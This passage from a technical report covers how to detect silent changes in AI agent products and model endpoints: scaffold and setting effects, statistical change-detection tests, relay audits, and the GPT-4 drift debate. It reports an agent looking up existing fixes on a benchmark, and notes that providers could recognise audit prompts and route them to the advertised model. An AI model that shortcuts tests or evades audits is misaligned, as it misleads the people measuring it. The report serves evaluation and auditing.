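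The two studies are compatible if scaffolds matter most when the model is running out of space in its context window or when the scaffold suits the model poorly. A faulty update to compaction, the shortening of earlier text, could then ruin long sessions without changing the product's score on a benchmark of short tasks. To catch such a fault, a tester needs some tasks long enough to fill the context window.

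Published scores give a rougher picture, because different teams produced them under different conditions. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, lists results for Claude Sonnet 4 on SWE-bench Verified from 64.9% in mini-SWE-agent to 72.7% in the vendor's scaffold. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Snorkel AI lists GPT-5.5 at 82.2% to 84.7% in three scaffolds, with error bars of about 2 points on each score. The gap was far wider on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026.

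Scaffolds affect cost more consistently than they affect success. *HarnessTax* (Pan and colleagues, 2026), as summarised by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, paired seven models with Claude Code, Codex CLI and pi, with three attempts at each task in samples of 30. The choice of scaffold changed cost far more than it changed success. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026), each success cost 5 to 30 times as much in Claude Code as in pi, with similar success rates. Claude Code sent much longer fixed instructions and took two to seven times as many turns.

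A tester who logs tokens and turns might notice a new scaffold even if the score doesn't change. One expensive run is weak evidence of a new scaffold, though. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimated that three identical runs of Hermes cost $0.24, $0.47 and $1.09. Cost also depends on whether the service can reuse text it has already processed. On one model, it reused most of pi's input and almost none of Claude Code's, which accounted for most of the difference between pi's $0.08 a run and Claude Code's $1.86.

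### Settings and token budgets

Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0 in nano-agent cut DeepSWE-preview's score from 31.4% to 20.4%. Devstral-2, whose usual temperature is 0.2, scored about the same at 0. A tester who chose temperature 0 to get more consistent results would have scored DeepSWE-preview 11 percentage points lower by using a setting its makers don't recommend.

Vendors choose most settings for users who leave the defaults alone. *Skill Roulette* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, used each vendor's default reasoning effort as of October 10, 2026, which was medium for Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code and low for GPT-6.1 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. Two products tested "at default settings" can therefore run at different effort levels. If either vendor later changed its default, someone who followed the same instructions would run a different test.

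Recording the scaffold's version helps. *AgenticVBench* (2026), a benchmark of video editing and similar work, notes that fixing a coding agent's version also fixes its built-in defaults, including sampling settings, system prompts, retry rules and tool descriptions. But some agents adjust their reasoning effort while they work, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, says evaluators can neither see nor correct these adjustments.

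The effect of a setting can depend on the scaffold too. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, the same method of controlling reasoning effort cut costs by about 19% in Claude Code and about 75% in DeepSeek's scaffold. A tester who measures the effect of lowering reasoning effort in one product can't assume it will be the same in another.

The limit on how many tokens an agent can use matters most in long jobs. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested models on cyber ranges, which are practice networks for hacking. According to OpenAI, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest limit. If a vendor quietly lowered the limit in a live product, its score could fall even if the model, scaffold and effort level stayed the same.

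### Machines, websites and applications

Coding agents install packages, build programs and run tests, so their performance also depends on the computer they use. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports internal experiments on Terminal-Bench 2.0 that compared six levels of computing resources while keeping the model, scaffold and tasks the same. At the strictest level, the system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded its recommended allowance. At the loosest level, there was no limit, and the score was 6 points higher than at the strictest.

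Extra resources mainly prevented crashes, up to three times the recommended allowance. The share of tasks that failed because of the machine fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but the score stayed within the noise because most of the agents that crashed had not been close to solving the task. Above three times the allowance, the score rose by almost 4 points while crashes fell by only 1.6 points, because agents could now finish with methods that had previously required too many resources. In one statistics task, some models start by installing a large collection of data-science packages, which uses up the memory on a small machine, while others write the mathematics themselves and need far less.

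Anthropic found a smaller effect of memory on SWE-bench, where agents with five times the usual memory scored 1.54 points higher across 227 problems with ten attempts at each. Its staff also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, probably because the API slows down in busy periods, but they did not measure this. A vendor can reserve servers for its own tests, which an outside tester can't easily do. When an agent product comes with its own virtual computer, the vendor also decides how much memory that computer has.

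The test environment can change even if the tester saves a copy of it. Terminal-Bench 2.0 came with a prebuilt, fixed software image for each task, but the tasks could still reach the internet. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) reported that outside dependencies had changed in nine of the 89 tasks. Eight tasks had too few resources for at least one valid solution, and others had instructions that did not match their tests. After the developers repaired 28 tasks, the score of Claude Code with Opus 4.6 rose by 12.1%.

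Terminal-Bench's developers later gave the benchmark version numbers that show how to treat old scores. With Terminal-Bench 4.0, a change in the first number means testers must run the agents again, for example because a task or its resources changed. A change in the second number means they can regrade the old attempts, and a change in the third means the old scores still hold.

Internet access can also let an agent find the answers. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, examined runs on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of coding tasks. Opus 4.8 Max had looked up the existing fix in 63% of its successful runs. When Cursor hid the projects' later history and restricted internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. A tester who tightened the rules between March and June could mistake this kind of drop for a decline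 in the product.

The application the agent operates can matter just as much. *A Decade in a Day* (Wu, Tao and Guo, 2026) kept the agent, tasks and checks the same and changed only the releases of six desktop programs. Both models tested did better on the newest release of every program than on the oldest. The biggest difference was in QGIS, a program for making maps. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 33% of the tasks in the oldest release and 65% in the newest, and DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 41% and 69%. A task counted as completed if any of three attempts succeeded.

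In one QGIS task, the agent had to draw a map of countries coloured by GDP in equal steps. In the old release, it tried to build eleven classes by hand and failed after 33 turns. The new release has a single command for equal steps, and the agent finished in 11 turns. The experiment shows that a score can rise a lot with no change to the agent. It does not show how one website redesign would affect a browser agent, because the releases were years apart and the agents wrote code for the programs instead of clicking on the screen.

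### Which effects stand out from chance

The table compares some of these effects with the typical spread of one run. The SDs in the first two rows are measurements. The next three are estimates that assume each task varies as much as in Bjarnason and colleagues' median set-up, where 500 tasks gave an SD of 1.5 points. The QGIS figure is an upper limit, because a pass-or-fail score on 54 tasks cannot have an SD above 6.8 points.

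| What changed | Study | Tasks | Difference in points | SD of one run in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold and its limits, Devstral-2 | Bjarnason and colleagues | 500 | 28.6 | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Temperature, DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent | Bjarnason and colleagues | 500 | 11.0 | 1.0 |
| Management of a small window | Lewis | 169 | 17 | about 2.6 |
| Strictest to loosest machine limits | Anthropic | 89 | 6 | about 3.6 |
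| Five times the memory | Anthropic | 227 | 1.5 | about 2.2 |
| Oldest to newest QGIS, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Wu and colleagues | 54 | 32 | at most 6.8 |

A single run of each version would reveal the largest effects, but not those of the machine limits. With an SD of 3.6 points, a tester would need about six runs at each level to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point difference. Detecting the 1.54-point effect of memory on SWE-bench would take about 33, and Anthropic made ten. Its result is more believable than that suggests, because the score rose at every step as memory increased, and a model that gets most tasks right or wrong every time would have a smaller SD. Still, the size of the effect is uncertain.

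Most of the large effects come from changes that a vendor is unlikely to make in one ordinary update, such as switching to an unsuitable scaffold or a QGIS release from years earlier. Liu and Han's limits of 2 to 5 points on the effect of many scaffold swaps are probably a better guide to a routine update that goes reasonably well. A tester who runs a 500-task benchmark once a month would miss many such updates, because detecting even a 5-point change reliably takes two runs of each version.

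Adding up effects from different experiments is also risky. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka moved three agents to a larger model, pi gained 0.0152 in AUC and OpenCode gained 0.0055. They had not planned this comparison between agents, and the difference was no longer clear when they tested the same programs on flights from the following year. However, Liu and Han's results also suggest that the effect of changing models depends on the agent, since OpenCode was behind with one model and ahead with another. If a vendor replaces the model and the scaffold in the same week, separate measurements of each change may not predict the combined result.

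### What the laboratory cannot show about live products

A researcher in a laboratory controls the settings and so knows what changed, but a tester of a closed product sees only the score. If the score falls by 6 points, the vendor may have lowered the temperature or the token budget, changed the scaffold, or moved the agent to a smaller virtual machine. Each of these changes could cause a fall of about that size, so the tester cannot identify the cause from the score alone.

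The run-to-run SD may not carry over to the product either. Bjarnason and colleagues left out scaffolds that use compaction. Compaction could increase variation by dropping an important detail in only some runs, or reduce it by removing distracting text. Testers therefore need to run their pilot on the product itself, and doing several runs on one day is the best way to keep vendor changes out of the estimate.

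Some experiments are possible only with open software. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent, while keeping the model fixed. It ran each release twice on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Testers of changing products would like to do something close to this, but 50 tasks are few. If results on these tasks vary as much as those of Bjarnason and colleagues, two neighbouring releases would have to differ by about 13 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A gradual trend over many releases would be easier to detect.

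Outsiders can run only partly controlled experiments on Claude Code, because Anthropic controls the filters and routing. The program also changes quickly. AgenticVBench used version 2.1.129 in May 2026, and Skill Roulette was using 2.1.296 by October 10. An experiment may therefore describe a version that most customers no longer use.

Laboratory experiments also cannot show how often vendors make changes that matter, or how large those changes usually are. The researchers chose the sizes of the changes themselves, often to make an effect visible. Evidence of what vendors do has to come from repeated measurements of live services or from vendors' own admissions, such as Anthropic's account of the faults that made Claude Code worse in 2026.

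## Detecting a changed model behind an endpoint

Running a benchmark is an expensive way to detect that a vendor has changed a model. One run of a 500-task benchmark takes 500 agent sessions, and a 5-point drop in the score has many possible causes. Several research groups have built cheaper tests of the model alone. These tests send short prompts to an endpoint, the network address at which a provider serves a named model, and check whether the answers still follow the same pattern. Running the cheapest test every hour costs about 14 cents a year.

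### The question in statistical terms

With fixed settings, a language model gives every possible answer to a prompt some probability. Let P(y | x) be the probability that an endpoint returned answer y to prompt x in March, and Q(y | x) the same probability in June. The tester has to decide between two hypotheses:

H₀: P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt x and answer y

H₁: P(y | x) ≠ Q(y | x) for at least one prompt and answer

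P and Q are the distributions of the endpoint's answers on two dates, and the tester sees only a sample from each. An unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the tester compares how often each answer appears. A good test raises few false alarms when P and Q are equal and has a high chance of detecting a difference when they are not. The alternative hypothesis, H₁, is that P and Q differ for any reason, including new weights, a hidden instruction or a different graphics chip.

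*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) puts the problem in this form. P can come from the same endpoint on an earlier date or from a trusted copy of the model.

### Comparing sampled texts

The test that Gao and colleagues recommend needs only the returned texts. For any two answers to the same prompt, it counts the positions at which they match. Then

distance = average match between two March answers + average match between two June answers − 2 × average match between a March and a June answer

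Suppose two March answers match at 20 of 50 positions on average, two June answers also match at 20, and a March answer matches a June answer at 14. The distance is 20 + 20 − (2 × 14) = 12. If nothing had changed, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

To find out whether a distance of 12 is more than chance would produce, the tester runs a permutation test, shuffling the date labels many times and recalculating the distance after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance of 12 or more.

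In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models with watermarked output or quantized weights (stored with fewer digits to save memory). In a harder version that compared characters, it detected every swap between unrelated models, but only 75% of swaps between the small and large versions of Llama 3.1. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints where nine companies served Meta's Llama models. The answers from 11 endpoints did not match those from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar, but running one every hour would not be cheap.

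### Tracking log probabilities

Some APIs also return the log probability of the most likely tokens, which is the natural logarithm of the chance the model gave each one. A log probability of −0.51, for example, means a chance of 60%. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", ask for one token back, and repeat the request several times on each date. Small numerical differences between identical requests make the log probabilities wobble, so the method compares averages:

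S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here n is the number of different tokens that appeared, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i on the two dates. If a token is missing from one response's list, the method gives it the lowest value on that list. This is a made-up example with two tokens and three requests on each date:

| Token | March | June | Averages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
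| Hello | −0.50, −0.51, −0.52 | −0.60, −0.61, −0.62 | −0.51 and −0.61 | 0.10 |
| Hi | −1.20, −1.22, −1.24 | −1.00, −1.02, −1.04 | −1.22 and −1.02 | 0.20 |

S is the average of 0.10 and 0.20, or 0.15. There are 20 ways to divide the six requests into two groups of three. Only the true division and its mirror image give an S as large as 0.15, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. This is the lowest p-value possible with three requests per date, so a test of that size can't reach the 5% level. With four requests per date, the p-value would be 2/70, or about 0.03, if again only the true division and its mirror image gave an S as large as the one observed.

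In this example, the chance of "Hello" fell from 60% to 54%. A tester who could only count how often "Hello" came up would need about 1,200 answers from each date to have an 80% chance of noticing the drop.

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to compare methods. For each of five open models, they made 58 altered versions by training the model a little more, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise to them. They tested each method on all 290 versions. The AUC measures how well a method tells changed models from unchanged ones, and guessing would get 0.5. The costs assume one test an hour at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

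| Method | Prompts | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | The letter "x" | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on a quiz | 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 25 texts to continue | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for log-probability tracking and the quiz overlap, so the cost advantage is much better established than the accuracy advantage. Model equality testing did poorly partly because many of the changes were tiny. It became reliable only when half the weights had been removed, whereas log-probability tracking could detect the removal of one weight in 1,024. A tester checking for a swap to a different model needs much less sensitivity than that.

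### Watching 189 endpoints

An hourly test runs 8,760 times a year, so at the usual 5% level it would raise about 440 false alarms on an endpoint that never changed. Chauvin and colleagues used a much stricter rule when they monitored live services. Every hour they compared the latest 24 hourly responses with the 24 before them. They reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An S of 1.0 means the probabilities of the listed tokens typically moved by a factor of 2.7.

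They followed 189 endpoints from 10 providers in this way for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. They did not follow every endpoint for the whole period, so their observations total 42.8 endpoint-years, which works out to 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. Two of the 37 appeared on both the free and the paid version of the same model, so the number of separate events is probably slightly lower.

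Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with openly published weights. Most of the monitored endpoints served such models, which explains part of the imbalance. But OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure together had three changes in 11.3 years of observation, or about 0.3 a year, compared with 1.1 a year for the other seven providers. Although users of an open model can look up its weights, they may have less assurance about what a provider runs under that model's name.

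Chauvin and colleagues asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not answer. Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. No provider confirmed a specific change, so the count of 37 is based only on statistical evidence. Most of the 37 are unlikely to be due to chance because the detection rule was strict, but such a rule would also miss small updates. Finding no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints is therefore good evidence against large changes but weak evidence against small ones.

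### Prompts with two nearly tied answers

Many endpoints don't return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes B3IT, a method that needs only the output. It relies on border inputs, which are prompts where the model's two top candidates for the first token have almost equal scores.

The temperature setting explains why these prompts are so sensitive. If two tokens have scores z₁ and z₂ and no other token is close, then at temperature T

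chance of the first token = 1 / (1 + e^(−(z₁ − z₂)/T))

When the top two tokens are exactly tied, each has a 50% chance of being chosen over the other at any temperature. Suppose a small update puts the first token's logit ahead by 0.02. At temperature 1, its chance rises to 50.5%, a change too small to notice. At temperature 0.01, it rises to 88%, and it approaches 100% as the temperature nears zero. If the first token's logit had already been ahead by 5, a further 0.02 would make no visible difference at any temperature. A low temperature therefore hides small changes on ordinary prompts and magnifies them on border inputs, where the top two tokens are nearly tied.

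Exact ties should almost never occur, but the rounding differences that make runs diverge at temperature 0 also make near-ties behave like ties. To find border inputs, B3IT sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It records 50 answers to each of five such prompts, then collects three new answers to each at every later check. If an unchanged prompt has a 50:50 split, its three answers will all match by chance a quarter of the time, but this would happen for all five prompts in only about one check in 1,000.

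On an enlarged TinyChange, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year, while the best other text-only method reached 0.88 for $67. A live trial checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's change log confirms one of them, with an entry dated January 29, 2026 showing that one Mistral model's name was redirected to a different, larger Mistral model. One confirmation is limited evidence, though more than the 189-endpoint study obtained, and it shows that the method can detect a complete replacement behind an unchanged name.

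B3IT found at least one border input on 78% of 131 endpoints. It needs a temperature at or near 0, so its tested form would not work on GPT-6 Astra, which accepts only the default temperature. It also needs access to the first word the model produces, so it failed on two endpoints where the provider hid the model's reasoning.

### Tests for relay services

A relay is a company that passes customers' requests on to a model's provider, often at a lower price. Customers can't see which model the relay calls, so the tester compares the relay with the official API instead of comparing one endpoint on two dates.

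In October 2026 Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, published a test built on simple choices, such as picking a number or a colour from a list. Models have habits in such choices, and the habits differ between models. The tester collects 1,000 answers to each of five prompts from the official API once, then 50 answers to each from the relay. A chi-squared test compares the two sets of frequencies for each prompt and gives a p-value, pⱼ. The method then combines the five:

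C = average of tan(π × (½ − pⱼ))

combined p = ½ − arctan(C)/π

One prompt with a very low p-value can make the combined p-value low even when the other four prompts show no evidence of a change. A p-value of 0.5 adds 0 to the sum, and a p-value of 0.001 adds 318. If one prompt gives 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the average C is 318 divided by five, or about 64, and the combined p-value is 0.005.

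For four widely used models, the test made the right decision more than 99.5% of the time, whether the endpoint served the claimed model or one of 15 others. Each audit took 250 requests and cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 real relays with knowledge questions that GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 can answer and cheaper models often can't. Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price differed from the official API on at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. A gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. One of the cheaper relays got 41% of the Opus questions right when the official API got all of them right, and it was just as far behind on a retest.

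Other relays gave different results when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. Of the 35 combinations of relay and model they retested, seven gained or lost a flag. One relay had matched the official GPT-6 Astra in the first round but was 25 points behind in the second, while another went from 24 points behind to 3. Some smaller reversals may be noise, because the researchers did not measure how often flags change when nothing else does. Anyone who runs an agent benchmark through a relay should therefore test the relay on the same days as the benchmark.

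### Alarms without a new model

Different hardware can set off these tests even when the weights are the same. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that sends 800 short requests every few hours and compares the answers with an earlier set. In December 2025 the monitor detected a change at Parasail, a company that hosts open models. Parasail confirmed that a machine had failed and that the company had switched hardware providers. In a laboratory check, replacing the program that runs the model also triggered an immediate alarm.

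Whether the Parasail alarm was false depends on the claim being tested. If a vendor promises only that the weights stay fixed, as Anthropic does for its snapshots, the alarm would not show that the promise was broken. But the output did change, so a tester can't assume that an old score still holds.

Some endpoints appear to change continually. Leshin and colleagues compared providers of one open model, Kimi K2, in November 2025. Nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint raised an alarm, while checks of the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, raised none. A provider that spreads requests over different machines can cause repeated alarms without updating the model. If all the March requests reach one machine and all the June requests reach another, a permutation test will report a change, however many requests the tester sends. Spreading the requests over a full day makes this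 less likely. The 189-endpoint study used 24-hour windows, which also gave busy and quiet hours equal weight on both sides of each comparison.

A more thorough remedy is to collect answers under many legitimate set-ups and raise the alarm threshold until none of them triggers it. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) did this with different temperatures, system prompts and levels of precision. The higher threshold made older methods much less sensitive. With 200 requests, model equality testing could no longer detect a provider that sent 10% of requests to a substitute model. The paper's own method detected this at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 ordinary endpoints. But it scores every answer with a local copy of the claimed model, so outsiders can't use it on Claude or GPT-6.

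An alarm doesn't identify what changed, even when the change is deliberate. In one experiment in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), an audit flagged 78% of swaps to a different model, but also 61% of cases where only the reasoning effort of the same model had changed. Miao and colleagues found that adding an instruction to answer in lower case or in a fixed format made their test reject a genuine DeepSeek model in at least 99% of audits. Their method can also name the most likely substitute, but it picks the closest match from a list of candidates, so it could name another model when only the system prompt had changed.

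An alarm also does not show that the product got worse at its tasks. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on coding questions, the distance between their texts explained only about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gaps. One of the 37 suspected changes in the 189-endpoint study altered the tokens but not the probabilities, probably because the service made a superficial change to how it splits text into tokens. An alarm is a good reason to rerun the benchmark, but the rerun still needs the usual number of repeats.

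### Changes that these tests miss

When a test detects no change, that result applies only to the kind of request the tester sent. For example, Claude Code switches to an older model when a filter detects cybersecurity content, and a test prompt consisting of the letter "x" will never trigger that switch. GitHub's automatic mode could likewise keep sending an easy test prompt to one model and a hard benchmark task to another, and the responses to the test prompt would look stable.

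Tests can also miss a substitution that affects some requests at random. Wu, Zhao and colleagues simulated a relay that answered a quarter of GPT-6 Astra requests with the smaller GPT-6 Luna. Their test flagged this partial substitution only 4% of the time, but flagged a complete replacement every time. A method that reads one token also can't detect a change that appears later in the answer, such as when a setting makes the model stop sooner.

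A provider could also recognise the test prompts and send them to the advertised model. The prompt "x" sent every hour from the same account is easy to spot. None of these studies caught a provider doing this, but their methods probably would not have revealed it. Hardware or cryptographic proof of which model ran would reveal it, but the provider has to supply that proof.

Most importantly for agent products, testing the endpoint does not detect changes to the scaffold. If an update breaks compaction in a coding agent, the model behind it will still pass every test in this section.

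### What a tester of agent products can use

Log probabilities are mostly unavailable. In the 189-endpoint study, Chauvin and colleagues also surveyed OpenRouter, a gateway to several hundred models, and found that 164 of 710 reachable endpoints (23%) returned them. Consumer agent products usually don't show them to users. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which makes one-token tests there more expensive.

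A tester can still send canary prompts, which are short fixed questions whose answers can give early warning of a change. For example, the tester might ask the product to pick one of ten colours, reply with the name alone and use no tools. If tools were allowed, a coding agent could run a random-number program, which would hide the model's own tendencies. Each canary needs a new session, since earlier text would influence the answer. If a colour comes up about half the time, collecting 50 answers on each of two dates gives an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 28 percentage points between them. Using several prompts together can detect smaller shifts. *KBF* (2026) uses questions about facts at the edge of what a model knows, which would also suit canaries.

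The vendor's system prompt and filters affect the response to a canary prompt sent through the product, so the response can change when they change as well as when the model does. This helps testers detect that something changed, but it makes the cause even harder to find.

The benchmark runs contain better evidence about routing, because they consist of the requests the tester cares about. A tester who has run each of 25 tasks ten times in March and ten times in June has as many samples as Gao and colleagues used in their simulations. Applying their test to the agent's first message in each run would need no extra requests. The tester should remove dates, folder names and other trivial differences before comparing the messages. Nobody appears to have measured how well this works on agents, so the tester should first try it on two sets of runs from the same week.

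Logs often include a field that names the model behind each response. A new name halfway through a test is strong evidence that the model changed, but an unchanged name is weaker evidence that it stayed the same, because the service fills in the field and a relay can enter any name there.

Recording the number of input tokens can also help detect changes. The count should stay nearly constant for identical requests, so even a modest jump can be detected without statistics. Wu, Zhao and colleagues found five relays that reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for the same requests, but could not tell whether the relays had added hidden text or counted tokens differently. In an agent product, a jump in the first request of an empty session may mean that the vendor has lengthened the system prompt or added tools. A test of the bare endpoint would miss such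 scaffold changes.

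## Repeated tests of live products over time

To find out whether a changed product does its job better or worse, a tester has to give it tasks on several dates and compare the scores. Customers cannot learn this from endpoint tests.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In the months after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, many users became convinced that it was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions. OpenAI offered both as snapshots through its API, so the study measured the difference between two named versions, not an unannounced change.

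In the first edition of the study, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version got 97.6% right and the June version 2.4%, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. They also gave both versions 50 easy programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. The share of answers that the site's automatic judge accepted fell from 52% to 10%.

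Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected to both tests. All 500 numbers tested were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "composite" (not prime) would have scored 0%. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version called almost every number prime and the June version called almost every number composite. In the code test, the June version had put formatting marks around its programs, which made the judge reject them. The original study had not checked whether the programs inside the marks were correct.

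In October 2023 Chen and colleagues published a revised edition that addressed both points. With the formatting removed, the March version solved 26 of the programming problems (52%) and the June version solved 35 (70%), so the apparent collapse became a gain, though one too small to rule out chance from the totals alone. GPT-4's accuracy on 500 primes and 500 composites still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%.

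The choice of composites explains why the March version did so much better here than in Narayanan and Kapoor's test. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of such composites are even or end in 5. A model that labeled those composite and everything else prime would score about 84% on the whole set. This shortcut would not have worked in Narayanan and Kapoor's test, which left out every number with a factor below 30. The March version's score matches the shortcut's, but that does not prove GPT-4 used it. When Chen and colleagues read eight of the March version's answers, they judged the reasoning mostly sound.

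Most of the fall in GPT-4's accuracy came from the June version no longer following the prompt's instruction to think step by step. The March version wrote 638 characters on average, while the June version wrote about four, just enough for a "No". Without that instruction, the two versions scored 59.6% and 51.0%, a much smaller gap. The pattern was even clearer in a second test, which asked the model to count numbers with a certain property. GPT-4's score fell from 83.6% to 35.2% with the instruction, but rose slightly without it, from 27.0% to 32.0%.

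Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, what it can do given a suitable prompt, from its behaviour, what it does in response to a particular prompt. A vendor builds most of the capability in months of expensive training, then adjusts the behaviour often and cheaply. In slides from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the study gave no evidence of lost capability, but that users needed slightly different prompts to get the same results.

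A lower score with a fixed prompt shows only that the product now does worse on that prompt. Before claiming that the product has lost an ability, a tester should also read the failed answers, regrade them without the formatting and try other reasonable prompts. The distinction matters less to a customer whose software sends the same prompt every day, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such software may break.

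"How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in a simple agent that answered questions by searching Wikipedia through a scaffold called LangChain. With GPT-4, the agent's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. The March version had sometimes found the right answer but written it in a form that LangChain could not read, so the scaffold returned an error message. With GPT-3.5, the score fell by almost 9 points. An agent's score can thus change a lot because a new model version works better or worse with the same scaffold.

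Chen and colleagues also counted how many individual answers had changed, because the total score can stay similar even when many answers change. On questions from a US medical exam, GPT-4's score fell by only about 4 points, but 12.2% of its answers were different. Some of that is ordinary variation between runs. On opinion-poll questions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between versions. This is far more than chance would explain, because when the researchers asked each version the same questions twice, only 2.8% of the March answers and 7.0% of the June answers differed.

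### Linking scores when old versions disappear

In 2023 Chen and colleagues could still run both versions in the same period, but the old version of an agent product is usually no longer available. *xbench* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested products such as OpenAI's o3 and Perplexity's research mode through their websites, as a customer would. The test had 50 recruitment tasks, such as finding people who match a job description, and 50 tasks about choosing social-media influencers for an advertising campaign.

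The xbench team ran most of the tests in May 2025 and said the products had no significant version updates in that period. They describe no check for silent changes, such as repeating some tasks at the end of the month. A small change would not have altered the winner on recruitment, since o3 scored 78.5 out of 100 and the next product scored 64.4. But only about 4 points separated third place from seventh, so the order of those products is much less certain.

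They planned to repeat the test every few months with new tasks. A later score of 62 would then be hard to compare with an earlier one, because both the product and the tasks would be different. Their proposed solution is item response theory, a statistical method that exam boards use to compare candidates who sat different papers. It gives each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty b, and predicts the chance that the agent completes the task:

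p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

If an agent's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of success is 50%. The parameter *a* measures how well the task separates stronger agents from weaker ones. A larger *a* makes the chance of success rise more steeply around the 50% point, although the xbench paper describes the opposite relationship.

The method needs something that links the two rounds of testing. In this made-up example, a reference agent took part in both:

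| System | June tasks | December tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Product, old version | 62% | withdrawn |
| Product, new version | not yet released | 62% |
| Reference agent, unchanged | 50% | 40% |

To keep the arithmetic simple, set a to 1 and treat all tasks in one round as equally difficult. The formula then becomes

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − b

For the reference agent, the left side is 0 in June and −0.41 in December. Its ability did not change, so the December tasks must be 0.41 harder. The product's left side is 0.49 in both rounds, so the new version's ability must be 0.41 higher than the old version's. On the June tasks, the new version's left side would be 0.90, which corresponds to a score of 71%. The product therefore improved by about 9 points, even though it scored 62% in both rounds.

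The calculation would be impossible without the reference agent. If December's tasks were all harder and the new version's ability were higher by the same amount, the formula would predict the same scores as if neither had changed. Tasks that appear in both rounds can provide the link instead, if their difficulty has not changed. That condition is a problem for xbench because its tasks depend on what the live web contains. A reference product on a vendor's website could also change silently. If it had become worse by December, the method would count its decline as harder tasks and overstate the tested product's gain.

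Linking also makes the estimate less precise. If each score in the example came from one attempt at each of 50 tasks, the gain of 0.41 would have a standard error of up to 0.58, so it could easily be due to chance. The formula assumes a single ability, so it would give a misleading average for an update that improved searching but damaged form-filling.

The xbench team tried the method on OpenCompass, a public leaderboard of models that replaces its questions every one to three months. The raw scores were not comparable across dates, but the estimated abilities rose steadily as new models came out. This is plausible, but there was no independent measure of the models' progress to check it against.

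### An interview agent scored for five months

Zhang and Esposito (2026) provide the most detailed study of one live agent in *Reliability of AI Agents*. They followed Zara, a voice-and-video agent that conducts job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. The study covers one firm's agent in its own setting, and the evidence consists of the firm's own ratings, code records and support tickets, most of which an outside tester would never see.

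Between late March and late August 2026, the firm's reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, roughly one every two weeks. They used a checklist of faults in nine areas, including long pauses, frozen video and the structure of the conversation. Zhang and Esposito combined the nine areas into one index and measured it in standard deviations. One standard deviation is the typical spread between individual interviews.

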